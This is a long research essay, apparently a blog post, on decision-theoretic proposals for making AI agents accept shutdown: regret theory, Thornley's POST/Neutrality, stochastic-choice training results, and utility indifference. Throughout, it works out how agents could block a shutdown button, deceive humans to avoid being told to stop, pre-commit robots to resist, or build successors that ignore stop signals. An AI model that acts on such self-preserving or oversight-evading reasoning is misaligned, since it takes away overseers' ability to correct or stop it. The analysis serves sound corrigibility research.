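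The theorem also assumes that the agent compares outcomes state by state, which isn't always natural. A gambler who loses at roulette may wish he had played craps, but he is unlikely to compare his loss with one particular roll of dice he never saw. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, model an agent that compares each result with the whole distribution it turned down. For this agent, transitivity no longer implies expected utility. Several well-known families of preferences fit this model and are transitive, including those with constant risk aversion and those that weight outcomes by their rank.

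None of these families keeps an agent from preferring Prevent to Leave if carrying on is a better outcome than shutting down. Leave compared with itself is a tie by definition. Replacing the chosen Leave with Prevent moves some probability from the worse outcome to the better one and keeps the rejected distribution the same, so Prevent must be preferred to Leave. The argument doesn't use transitivity, so it also covers the intransitive members of the class.

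### Getting a cycle to the button

Cycles at the button are possible, but the examples are somewhat contrived. Suppose an agent that isn't shut down will draw one of three tasks, worth 1, 2 or 3, and the draw depends on exactly when it acts. Leave, Prevent and Cause take slightly different amounts of time. In three equally likely states, they would give the agent the results of A, B and C respectively if the button weren't pressed. Shutdown is worth 0. The actions don't change the probability of drawing any task, so the case fits Thornley's definition of a shutdown-influencing state.

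Let the press probabilities be 0.1 after Prevent, 0.15 after Leave and 0.2 after Cause, and suppose that any press that would follow a safer action would follow a riskier one too. Leave now beats Prevent by 0.33, Prevent beats Cause by 1, and Cause beats Leave by 0.3. The agent prefers leaving the button alone to blocking it, just because of how the luck happens to line up. (This also violates Thornley's condition about shifting probability between things the agent is indifferent between.)

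No one could rely on this result. If Prevent and Cause swapped their draws, luck would favor Prevent over Leave. The effect also disappears when blocking makes a larger difference to the probability of a press. If that probability is 10% after Prevent, the agent prefers Leave only if the probability after Leave is below about 21%. At 30%, as in the earlier examples, it prefers Prevent.

A more deliberate use of intransitivity relies on Fishburn's theory, which lets ψ compare outcomes that aren't ranked by a single number. Even outcomes that are certain can then form a cycle. Suppose an agent doesn't mind having blocked the button, other things equal, and generally prefers carrying on to shutting down by 1. The one exception is that it has no preference between carrying on after blocking the button and shutting down after leaving it alone. If the probability of a press is 0.1 after Prevent,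 0.3 after Leave and 0.9 after Cause, the agent prefers Leave to Prevent by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and Leave to Cause by 0.6.

So violating Transitivity can, in theory, keep an agent away from the button. But this result comes from the exception, a targeted insensitivity to the benefits of blocking, rather than from regret. For the exception to apply, the agent would have to recognize every kind of blocking. Thornley raises the same worry about training agents to dislike manipulation. Leave's margin over Prevent also depends on blocking being unreliable, since the two would tie if Prevent always worked.

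### Choosing from a cycle

Thornley's framework makes no prediction when an agent's preferences over the available actions form a cycle. He assumes that an agent reliably avoids any action it disprefers to another available one. In a cycle, the agent disprefers every action to some other, so this assumption rules them all out. The original regret theory also made no prediction in such cases, because it covered only choices between two options.

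Fishburn keeps the pairwise comparisons and lets the agent randomize. In his theory, there is always some mixture of the available options that no option beats. For A, B and C, that mixture gives each an equal chance. For the agent with the three draws, the mixture is Leave with a probability of 61%, Prevent with 18% and Cause with 20%, so even this contrived agent manipulates the button more than a third of the time. When one action beats each of the others, the agent picks it with certainty, and at the ordinary button that action is Prevent.

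In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), Loomes and Sugden also extend the theory to larger menus and contrast their version with Fishburn's. A larger menu has several rejected options, so the theory needs a rule for which of them count toward regret. One simple rule is to compare each option with the best result available in each state, as minimax regret does, and weight the regrets by the states' probabilities.

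With two outcomes, this still favors Prevent, because Leave involves regret more often than Prevent does, by exactly g − f, whatever else is on the menu. With more outcomes, adding an option matters again. Suppose the probability of an intended press is 0.3, blocking lowers the payoff by 2, and there is a risky project that yields 20 if no press is intended and −20 if one is.

| Option | Payoff if they intend to press | Payoff if they don't | Expected squared regret, no project | Expected squared regret, with project |
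|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 10 | 19.2 | 89.2 |
| Prevent | 8 | 8 | 2.8 | 100.8 |
| Risky project | −20 | 20 | – | 235.2 |

The agent blocks the button if it has no project and leaves the button alone if it has one. So menu dependence can arise even when the agent knows the probabilities, as long as regrets don't simply add up. Fishburn's agent compares Prevent with Leave and with the project separately, prefers Prevent both times, and so blocks the button with or without a project.

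The protection has the same weakness as before. Suppose an agent predicts its later choices and counts only what it would actually do. With these numbers, it would give up almost 2 to delete the project beforehand, and it would then block the button.

### Money pumps

The best-known objection to cyclic preferences is that they make an agent exploitable. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) sets out the standard argument, in which an exploiter offers the agent a series of trades that each look like an improvement. An agent that starts with A will pay a little to swap A for C, a little more to swap C for B, and again to swap B for A. It then has what it started with, minus three payments. With squared regrets, the agent in the example would pay as much as 0.24 for each swap. After nine swaps at that price, it would have paid more than 2, the expected value of each option.

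Loomes and Sugden reply that, under their more general theory, such a person won't get caught in an endless cycle and can't be pumped into bankruptcy. This limited defense looks sound, because the pump assumes that the agent treats each swap as a fresh choice between two things. An agent that sees A, B and C as one menu chooses once among the three, and its pairwise preferences needn't determine which one it picks.

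Foresight helps too. If the agent knows that exactly three swaps are coming, it can predict that it would accept the last one, so trading C for B would leave it with A after three payments. It prefers to keep C, so it pays only once and stops.

How well these defenses work depends on whether earlier offers stay open. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* describes John Quiggin's version of regret theory for larger menus, in which a bookie who makes a series of offers must leave all the previous ones open. This requirement blocks the money pump and allows the agent to have a different utility function for each menu. But an exploiter has no reason to keep old offers open. If he withdraws each offer before making the next, the agent is protected only if it still takes lost options into account, as Halpern and Leung's agents can, or foresees the later offers.

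So a regret theorist avoids the money pump by making choice depend on the menu or its history. This position is respectable, but for the shutdown problem it replaces a violation of Transitivity with one of Option Set Independence and leaves the same opportunities for editing the menu.

If an agent's preferences over actions at the button really do form a cycle, whoever controls the order of its choices can influence which action it ends up taking. That is also a greater danger here than losing money. If the agent with the three draws were first offered Cause or Prevent, it would choose Prevent, and if it were then offered Leave or Prevent, it would settle on Leave. If it were offered Leave or Prevent first, it would choose Leave, and then it would choose Cause over Leave. An agent able to arrange its own later choices could influence its final action in the same way.

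### Whether people have cyclic preferences

Regret theory began as a description of how people choose, and the evidence for its most distinctive prediction, cyclic preferences, has weakened. Experiments going back to the 1950s, including one by Loomes and colleagues in 1991, found apparently systematic cycles, but critics replied that most of these could be random errors. Testing the prediction is difficult partly because people differ, so a set of gambles that would produce a cycle in one person may miss the relevant range for another.

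Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, dealt with this by measuring each person's preferences first. They had 54 students in Rotterdam choose between gambles, and used the choices to find, for each student, a series of money amounts separated by steps that were equal in terms of regret. They then built 14 sets of three gambles from these amounts. In most of the comparisons, one gamble was better by several steps in one state and worse by fewer steps in each of the other two, much as in the example of A, B and C. Anyone who gave large regrets more than proportional weight should have chosen in a circle.

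Few of the students made cyclic choices, and the cycles that appeared were consistent with random error. The students departed from expected utility, but prospect theory, which keeps transitivity and lets the outcomes within a single gamble affect each other's weight, predicted their choices significantly better than the intransitive theories. One experiment with 54 students doesn't settle the matter, but the conditions in this one were unusually favorable to regret theory.

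Even genuine cycles in the laboratory might not carry over to important decisions. *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2021) presents a regret-based model in which preferences can cycle among options close together without cycling among options far apart. On their reading, the experiments needn't imply intransitive choices about investments or insurance. For an agent with large plans, carrying on and shutting down would be very far apart.

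## Indifference about when shutdown comes

Under regret theory, an agent has no reason to block or cause a press only if it gives no weight to the difference between carrying on and shutting down. Thornley's solution to the shutdown problem is an agent with this feature, but one that gives up Completeness instead of Transitivity. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) recommends training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

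Suppose the agent wants paperclips. It prefers making 5 in two steps to making 4 in two steps, but it has no preference between making 1 in one step and making a million or more in two. This is an extreme preferential gap, so the Second Theorem, which assumes no gaps, doesn't apply.

Thornley defines "preference" purely by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X over Y, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks each. That makes POST fairly simple to train for. The length of a trajectory doesn't depend on what humans want, but whether an action counts as resisting shutdown partly does, since avoiding shutdown by satisfying the user is fine and avoiding it by manipulating the user isn't.

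### From no preference to no payment

Thornley argues that a competent agent never faces a choice between a short life and a long one outside training, which answers the worry that an agent choosing at random between them would resist shutdown half the time. If the agent gave some lifespan a probability of zero, no evidence could change its mind, so it will give every lifespan at least a small probability whatever it does. Its choices are therefore between lotteries that have the same possible lifespans but differ in how likely each one is.

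For these choices, Thornley adds a condition about paying to shift probabilities. If an ice cream shop chose your free flavor by spinning a wheel, and you had no preference between any of the flavors, you wouldn't bribe the server to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lifespans shouldn't pay to make one of them more likely. Thornley calls the result Neutrality. If lotteries X and Y have the same possible lifespans, and X is at least as good as Y given each lifespan and better given some lifespan, the agent always picks X, whatever the probabilities of the lifespans.

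His main example gives a paperclip-making agent a choice between allowing and resisting shutdown. Resisting uses up one paperclip's worth of effort.

| Action | Paperclips in a one-step life | Paperclips in a two-step life | Chance of the longer life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it because, for each possible length of its life, Allow yields one more paperclip than resisting.

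Thornley adds Maximality to cover larger menus. Under this rule, the agent never picks an option if it prefers another available one, and it picks at random among the rest. So it never picks Resist when Allow is available. Minimax regret does not guarantee this, because adding an option can reverse the agent's choice between leaving the button alone and blocking it.

All this assumes that resisting shutdown uses up resources. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, because time and energy spent on resisting can't also go into making paperclips. If blocking the button uses none, as in the First Theorem, Neutrality doesn't determine whether the agent blocks it. The agent might also block the button by accident, for example by building its factory on top of it because that was the best site. Thornley proposes having several separate ways of shutting the agent down, so that it is unlikely to disable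 them all by chance.

### Trading one lifespan against another

Neutrality alone settles too few choices for an agent to be useful. Suppose one action earns $1 now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and $3 at the next step if the agent is still running. The first is better if the agent is shut down before the next step, and the second is better otherwise, so Neutrality doesn't determine which to take, even if the probability of early shutdown is only 1%.

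Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Let u_l(X) be the expected utility of lottery X given that the agent's life has length l. The agent picks X over Y whenever

Σ u_l(X) > Σ u_l(Y), summed over the possible lengths.

The investment scores 0 + 3 = 3 and the quick dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. Designers can set the relative scales of the different lengths by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable pairs of lotteries. For example, they could make it act as though early shutdown were unlikely. Once they have set the scales, the agent can't change them by changing the probability of shutdown.

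The derivation relies on Transitivity. Suppose X has the higher total but does worse than Y at one length. Thornley shifts utility from the lengths where X is ahead to the length where it is behind, in small steps that each leave the agent indifferent, until the adjusted lottery is at least as good as Y at every length. The agent ranks that lottery above Y by Neutrality, and therefore ranks X above Y by Transitivity.

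The resulting agent behaves like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down, although its beliefs may be accurate. Among lotteries with the same possible lengths, it ranks them by a single number, so its preferences there are complete, transitive and independent of the menu. Its preferences have gaps only between options that a deployed agent never has to choose between.

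### The same pattern written as regret

Regret theory can imitate much of this. Let ψ(x, y) be the payoff difference when two trajectories have the same length, and 0 when they don't. For independent lotteries, the comparison becomes

φ(X, Y) = Σ P(l | X) × P(l | Y) × [u_l(X) − u_l(Y)],

where P(l | X) is the probability of a life of length l under X. Allow beats Resist by 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 for the short life plus 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 for the long one, or 0.18 in total. More generally, if X is at least as good as Y at every length and better at one, every term is at least zero and one is positive. So this lifespan-blind agent satisfies Neutrality too.

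It also satisfies POST. On the usual reading, where a score of zero means indifference, its preferences are complete but intransitive. It is indifferent between any long life and a short life worth either 1 or 2, yet it prefers the short life worth 2 to the one worth 1. Thornley would call these zeros gaps, since improving one option doesn't make the agent prefer it. If each of the agent's options led to one trajectory for certain, it wouldn't matter which description we used.

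The difference shows up when lotteries mix lifespans. Consider three options:

| Option | Payoff if life is short | Payoff if life is long | Chance of a long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 20% |
| A′ | 0 | 10 | 80% |
| B | 5 | 0 | 50% |

A might be a slow project, A′ the same project combined with blocking the button, and B a stopgap that is useful only if shutdown comes early. The agent is indifferent between A and A′, as it should be. But B beats A by 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1, and A′ beats B by 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = 3.5. Once B is available, A′ is the only option that nothing beats, so under Maximality the agent always blocks the button, even though it never chooses B.

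The leak comes from the weights, which count each length of life in proportion to its probability under both options. A short life is likely under A, so the comparison of B with A depends mostly on short lives, where B does well, but the comparison of B with A′ depends mostly on long lives, where B does badly. The agent doesn't care directly about the chance of a long life, but that chance determines how much each of its other concerns counts.

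The problem remains even if blocking lowers the payoff by 1. A then beats A′ by 0.32, A′ beats B by 3, and B still beats A by 1, which is a cycle, so maximality now rules out all three options. If the agent instead randomizes as in Fishburn's theory, it picks A 69% of the time, A′ 23% and B 7%. It would never block if A and A′ were the only options, but with B available it blocks nearly a quarter of the time. A series of offers could also lead the agent to block, because it would swap A for B and then B for A′.

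An example in Thornley's appendix leads to an even worse result. Take three equally likely states, and let the agent compare payoffs state by state:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, short life | 3, short life | 3, short life |
| First swap | 4, short life | 4, short life | 1, long life |
| Second swap | 5, short life | 2, long life | 2, long life |
| Third swap | 3, long life | 3, long life | 3, long life |

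At every swap, the agent gains 1 in two states, and in the remaining state only its lifespan changes, which it ignores. It would therefore give up any amount below 1 to make each swap. By the end, it could have given up almost the entire payoff of 3 to turn a certain short life into a certain long one. If it foresaw the later swaps, it would compare the two ends of the chain directly and have no preference. Three more swaps would complete a circle, which Thornley uses to argue that a POST agent without cyclic preferences can't have any preference between lotteries that share only some of their possible lengths.

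Neutrality+ avoids this problem. It gives A and A′ a score of 10 each and B a score of 5, so adding B doesn't affect the choice between A and A′. If blocking carries a penalty of 1, the score of A′ falls to 8 and the agent picks A.

An agent with incomplete preferences can be neutral about its lifespan and still be transitive, because a preferential gap, unlike indifference, doesn't have to carry over from one comparison to the next. Transitivity then requires the agent to weigh lifespans in a way that doesn't depend on how likely they are. The regret agent gives up Transitivity to get its neutrality, so nothing stops its weights from changing with every comparison.

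### When a longer life is good news

Even so, Neutrality+ doesn't remove every incentive to resist. Thornley discusses a version of the paperclip example in which the agent learns that it is powerful if it survives an attempt to resist. Resisting still yields no paperclips in a short life, but the agent now expects 10 in a long one, compared with 3 if it allows shutdown. Neutrality doesn't settle this choice. With equal scales, Neutrality+ gives Resist a score of 10 and Allow a score of 4, so the agent resists.

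Thornley expects such cases to do little harm, since surviving after feeble resistance would be even stronger evidence of power than surviving after determined resistance. He adds an option in which the agent uses very few resources to resist, expects 11 paperclips if it survives, and raises its chance of a long life only from 10% to 10.01%. The neutral agent prefers this option to determined resistance, so its attempt to resist almost never succeeds.

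The lifespan-blind regret agent does much worse here. It prefers feeble resistance to determined resistance, determined resistance to allowing shutdown, and allowing shutdown to feeble resistance. If it randomizes as in Fishburn's theory, it chooses determined resistance about 54% of the time.

Thornley faces a more awkward problem, which he calls managing the news. Suppose an agent is about to learn the result of a coin toss, and will earn $2 over its first two steps whatever the result. If the toss goes one way, the agent will survive for a third step but earn nothing more. If it goes the other way, the agent could earn another $3 at the third step, but humans will probably shut it down first. Suppose also that the agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown if the $3 is available.

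| Action | Earnings in a short life | Average earnings in a long life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build the robot | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Build the robot | 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 |

The robot changes which outcomes make up the long lives, so that a long life is more often profitable, but it doesn't increase what the agent earns in any particular outcome. The agent would pay up to about $0.42 at the first step to build it, so the incentive to resist has moved to an earlier decision.

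Thornley replies that an agent that can't bind itself in advance won't resist after the toss, because by then resisting would only shift it between lifespans at a loss. Humans can also make such commitments expensive, and the agent in his example doesn't build the robot if it costs $1. Since the agent doesn't care whether building the robot gets it shut down early, it also won't spend anything extra to hide what it is doing. With these replies, the problem looks manageable as long as people are watching and commitments are hard to make. But agents that write software can often cheaply create something that acts on their behalf, so it may be hard to keep such commitments expensive.

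### Keeping the gaps open

Like cycles, gaps in an agent's preferences raise a worry about exploitation. Suppose a POST agent starts with a short life worth 2. It has no preference between that and a long life worth 1, so it might accept a swap. It also has no preference between the long life and a short life worth 1, so it might swap again. It would then have a short life worth 1 when it could have kept one worth 2. Some people argue that a capable agent would notice this danger and fill in the gaps, which would bring back its preferences about shutdown.

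The standard reply is resolute choice. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen turns it into a formal choice rule. Roughly, the agent looks at all the plans available at the start, rules out any plan that is worse than another, picks one of the rest and sticks to it. The plan that ends with a short life worth 1 is worse than the plan of never swapping, so the agent won't carry it out. It can still accept the first swap, but then it must refuse the second.

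Critics of resolute choice object that it makes an agent's preferences depend on the past. *Money-Pump Arguments*, for example, treats such dependence as irrational. Thornley replies that designers need only know whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, which it clearly can. That seems right, but resolute choice raises another difficulty for the shutdown problem. After the first swap, the agent in the example refuses the short life every time, and an observer would conclude that it prefers to live longer. If an agent's history contained enough offers like this, its preferential gaps might stop showing up in its behavior.

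The difficulty matters less if Thornley is right that deployed agents only ever choose between lotteries with the same possible lengths, because a neutral agent has few exploitable gaps in its preferences between such lotteries. But the robot example suggests that its preference between two lotteries can reverse when both are mixed with a third, and Thornley accepts that this exposes it to other money pumps. He thinks that rewriting its own preferences in response would be difficult for the agent and have drawbacks.

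Petersen also has a shorter route from POST to Neutrality, which Thornley reports from unpublished work. It groups together all the trajectories that no gap separates, which for a POST agent means grouping them by length. The agent then prefers X to Y if X is at least as good within every group and better within at least one. This rule is very close to Neutrality, so anyone who thinks the probabilities of the groups should matter will reject it.

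### Training agents to be neutral

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that always make the same choice in the same situation, because some such policy is always optimal if the agent can tell what situation it is in. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proposed a reward that encourages varied choices. The agent goes through the same environment many times without being able to remember its earlier runs. On run i, its reward is

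λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (score ÷ best possible score at the chosen length),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is how often it has already chosen this length, and k is how many lengths are available. If λ is 0.9, there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long life twice, choosing it a third time multiplies the reward by 0.9, while switching multiplies it by 1.11. Since the agent can't remember which length it chose before, it can't simply alternate. The best it can do is to randomize.

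The experiments took place in gridworlds, which are small grids where an agent moves around collecting coins and can delay shutdown by stepping on one of the squares. Thornley and colleagues scored agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of how long to run before shutdown. It is 1 if the agent picks each of two lengths half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. Simple agents trained separately on each grid learned to score well on both measures.

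Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved on to neural networks and tested them on grids they hadn't seen. They trained the networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. The results in the October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents* were as follows:

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.75 | 0.74 |
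| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The researchers were surprised that the neutral agents were more useful. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, but the neutral agents' performance dropped less on new grids. This may be a side benefit of training on both lengths, though it could also be peculiar to gridworlds.

The same team fine-tuned four language models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters. Each prompt described a task and asked the model to choose when to be shut down and how well to do the work. After training with the new reward, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning. A steady three-to-one split would score about 0.81. The models almost always chose the better work for whichever length they picked. The first version of the paper had reported nearly perfect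 neutrality for one model, but the researchers later found that the order of the options had partly caused their results. They reran the experiments with larger models and randomized the order.

In their most relevant test, the models could accept lower scores to make early shutdown less likely. In one prompt, a model summarizing a legal case has a 65% chance of early shutdown, and its work will score 3 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. It can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an expected utility maximizer would write it, while a neutral agent wouldn't. The models were trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain, so this tests whether models with no preference between early and late shutdown also decline to give up score to change the odds.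 Thornley's theory depends on that step.

The new reward made models less likely to give something up to influence shutdown. The share of answers in which they did so was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the model, and 17 to 27 points lower when the expected benefit was small. This is encouraging, but Neutrality would require the share to be zero. The models were also only stating a decision about an imaginary script, and a model that could really disable its off-switch might behave differently.

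### What neutrality costs the user

Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much performance. He compares them to someone who concludes that he should never pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off having kept the money. That person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise does its best given each lifespan but ignores its power to extend its life. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short life and a thousand in a long one. If it picks each length half the time and collects every coin it can, it gets perfect scores on the researchers' measures of neutrality and usefulness, but it averages about 500 coins when it could have had 1,000.

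Cullen and colleagues recognize that expected score would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but they avoid it because an agent could do well on it only by always choosing the longer life. Thornley also anticipates the tax argument, with the example of a shady character who asks for $10 to protect your car. Refusing is a mistake because you would rather pay and have an intact windshield than keep the money and have a smashed one. The neutral agent doesn't similarly prefer a long life with the tax to a short life without it. This shows that the agent isn't confused about its own goals, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's complaint, which is about whether the agent serves our goals.

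How much the loss matters depends on why the agent would shut down. If shutdown comes only when humans decide on it, an agent that does nothing to delay it leaves that decision to them, as intended. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so the agent can still protect itself from other dangers. In his example, a trash-collecting robot waits for a gap in the traffic because being hit by a car would reduce its output without changing when the signal comes.

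The loss is more serious when misbehavior provokes a shutdown. Thornley imagines an agent that can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. It will earn another $100 at the next step if it is still running, which is 99% likely if it works honestly and 1% likely if it steals. Working honestly is worth $100 on average and stealing is worth $3, but the neutral agent steals, because stealing is better by $1 whether or not it is shut down before the next step. The threat of shutdown therefore doesn't deter it. Thornley replies that humans can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. But they would have to do this separately for each kind of misbehavior they discovered, and some kinds could do lasting damage before anyone shut the agent down.

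### Putting the instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues proposed a different solution in December 2025. They also use incomplete preferences, but only to describe humans who can't compare some of their options. For shutdown, they give up the Archimedean property, which roughly means that no good is infinitely more important than another.

They begin with a robot that adds a bonus γ to the value of its work whenever it follows the human's instruction to shut down or stay on. To guarantee obedience, γ must exceed anything the robot could gain by disobeying. If it could gain up to 10 by disobeying on each task, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task but not for two, and no finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because the robot would then value good and bad work equally as long as it obeyed. They therefore rank options by obedience first and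 use the value of the work only to break ties.

This is an appealing way to make a robot obey without the randomizing or the gaps. But in the model, the human has already given the instruction when the robot chooses. Suppose instead that the robot can influence whether the instruction comes. Its work is worth 10 if it continues and nothing if it shuts down. There is a 30% chance that the human will tell it to stop, which it can reduce to 10% by making its work look better than it is. It will obey in either case, so the two options tie on obedience. The robot then chooses by the expected value of its work, which is 9 if it misleads the human and 7 if it is honest. It would therefore give up as much as 2 to lower the chance of being told to stop, even though it would shut down at once if told to.

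## The correcting term that makes an agent indifferent to the button

An agent that obeys every instruction may still try to influence which instruction it gets, because shutting down gives it less utility than carrying on. Utility indifference is meant to remove this incentive. The designer adds a correcting term to the value of shutting down, so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. Utility indifference is the only design Thornley mentions that violates Option Set Independence.

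In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An ordinary AI that planned to defect would first take control of the detonator. An AI that counted its own destruction as no worse than success would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail. Making an AI indifferent in this way doesn't require understanding its goal, which is much of the method's appeal.

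### The 2015 criteria

The best-known version of the correction comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, which also set out what accepting correction should involve. In their sense, a corrigible agent tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new agents. For an agent with a shutdown button, they turn this into five requirements:

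- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to cause a press.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Thornley's version of the problem drops the requirements that the agent repair its button and pass on its shutdown behavior. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing the button to be pressed, because perhaps an agent should encourage people to stop it if its actions are leading to catastrophe.

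### How the correction works

Soares and colleagues start with two utility functions: U_N for normal operation and U_S, which rewards shutting down. The agent takes an action a, observes whether a press comes, and then acts again. If a press simply switched the agent from U_N to U_S, its behavior would depend on how generously U_S rewarded shutdown. With too small a reward, the agent would pay to prevent a press. With too large a reward, it would pay to cause one, perhaps by doing something alarming. No fixed reward stays right for long, because an agent that wins the lottery suddenly expects more from carrying on. They therefore let the reward adjust:

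U = U_N if no press comes,

U = U_S + f(a) if a press comes,

where f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first part of f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Suppose again that carrying on is worth 10, shutting down is worth 0, and manipulating the button reduces utility by 2.

| Action | Value if no press comes | Value if a press comes, uncorrected | Correction | Value if a press comes, corrected |
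|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Prevent | 8 | −2 | 10 | 8 |
| Cause | 8 | −2 | 10 | 8 |

Leave is now worth 10 and the other two actions are worth 8, however likely a press is. The agent leaves the button alone if blocking it would lose any utility, whereas a minimax-regret agent blocks it at a loss of 2. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with the correcting term won't give up anything just to change the probability of a press. If manipulating the button loses no utility, as in the First Theorem's setting, the three actions tie.

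### Whether this is menu dependence

Option Set Independence matters here because the Second Theorem implies that indifference between a press and no press must be rare. If a press would end the life of Thornley's fact-discovering agent early with 3 facts, and the agent could otherwise discover 4, the correction makes it indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 4 in a long one. If a better library would let it discover 5, it would be indifferent between the same short life and 5 facts in a long one. The agent prefers 5 facts to 4, so these attitudes can't both belong to one transitive ranking, and the value of the short life depends on the options in the other branch.

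The correcting term is menu-dependent in Thornley's sense, but more narrowly than minimax regret, because the correction for each action depends only on what could follow that action. Adding a third option therefore can't reverse the choice between Leave and Prevent. The agent also doesn't gain from editing its menu, as a regret minimizer can. If the agent could start a project worth 20 once it knew that no press was coming, Leave would be worth 20 and Prevent 18. It would still leave the button alone, and it would have no reason to delete the project first. "Branch-dependent" might be a better description, since shutting down takes its value from the branch in which the agent carries on.

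### Planning for a world without presses

Because the two branches have the same expected value, the agent ranks its actions by their expected value in the branch without a press, E[U_N | no press, a]. This ranking causes all the failures that Soares and colleagues report.

The most direct consequence of the correcting term is that the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. For example, it wouldn't give up anything to save its work before a possible shutdown. It would also accept a bet that paid 1 if nobody pressed the button and lost 1,000 if someone did, however likely a press was, because the correction would make up the whole loss. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves a general version of this. If an agent can't influence the probability of an event, and its reward is constant whenever the event happens, it behaves exactly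 as if it believed the event to be impossible.

This fault differs from the old incentive because the agent neglects the press instead of trying to influence it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, accepts this neglect as part of the design. He wanted to avoid giving a powerful AI a false belief, which could have unpredictable effects, so he adjusted its values instead. He concedes that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value after the value change for a tiny gain beforehand.

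### Making the press follow bad luck

The old incentive returns when the agent can influence the circumstances in which the button is pressed. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. The agent can just watch, or it can first build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Watching is worth 5. Building the arm is worth 10, because once the arm exists, no press means the coin landed heads. The agent would give up almost 5 to build it.

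The same reasoning makes long-shot gambles attractive. A ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000 is worth 1,000 to the agent if it can arrange for the button to be pressed after every loss. Soares and colleagues add that an agent without access to its button might commit to doing damage after disappointing results, so that people would press the button. If people tended to shut the agent down after what it considered good news, it would have an incentive to change those people.

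In Thornley's shutdown-influencing states, the agent's actions change only the probability of a press, so his definition excludes these cases. The correction works only in those states. His neutral agents have a similar problem with managing the news, but they do it to make long lives more valuable, whereas these agents do it for lives without a press.

### Buttons and successors that nobody maintains

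The agent also has no reason to keep its button working. It would dismantle the button if the parts were worth 0.1 to its project, and it wouldn't give up 0.1 to repair it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* finds a simple form of indifference brittle for a related reason. In that analysis, the agent accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its utility, but otherwise it may bypass the button or turn itself into an agent without one.

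Successors raise the same difficulty with higher stakes. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery. Suppose making the machinery obey a stop signal lowers utility by 0.1, and machinery that ignored the signal would do damage worth −1,000 after the button was pressed.

| Machinery | Value if no press comes | Value if a press comes, uncorrected | Correction | Value if a press comes, corrected |
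|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the signal | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores the signal | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent builds machinery that ignores the signal because the correction compensates it for the damage. In both cases the fault is again neglect, since the agent wouldn't give up anything to remove the button or make a successor disobedient. But a successor built without the correction could have the original incentive to block the button.

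Soares and colleagues thought this failure would be harder to fix than the coin problem, because the correction depends on compensating the agent for such losses. They say Armstrong's own version avoids it, though that version still leads to bad gambles. Armstrong says only that a small change may resolve it.

### Changing what the agent imagines

None of the repairs proposed since then has resolved this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes how to build an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

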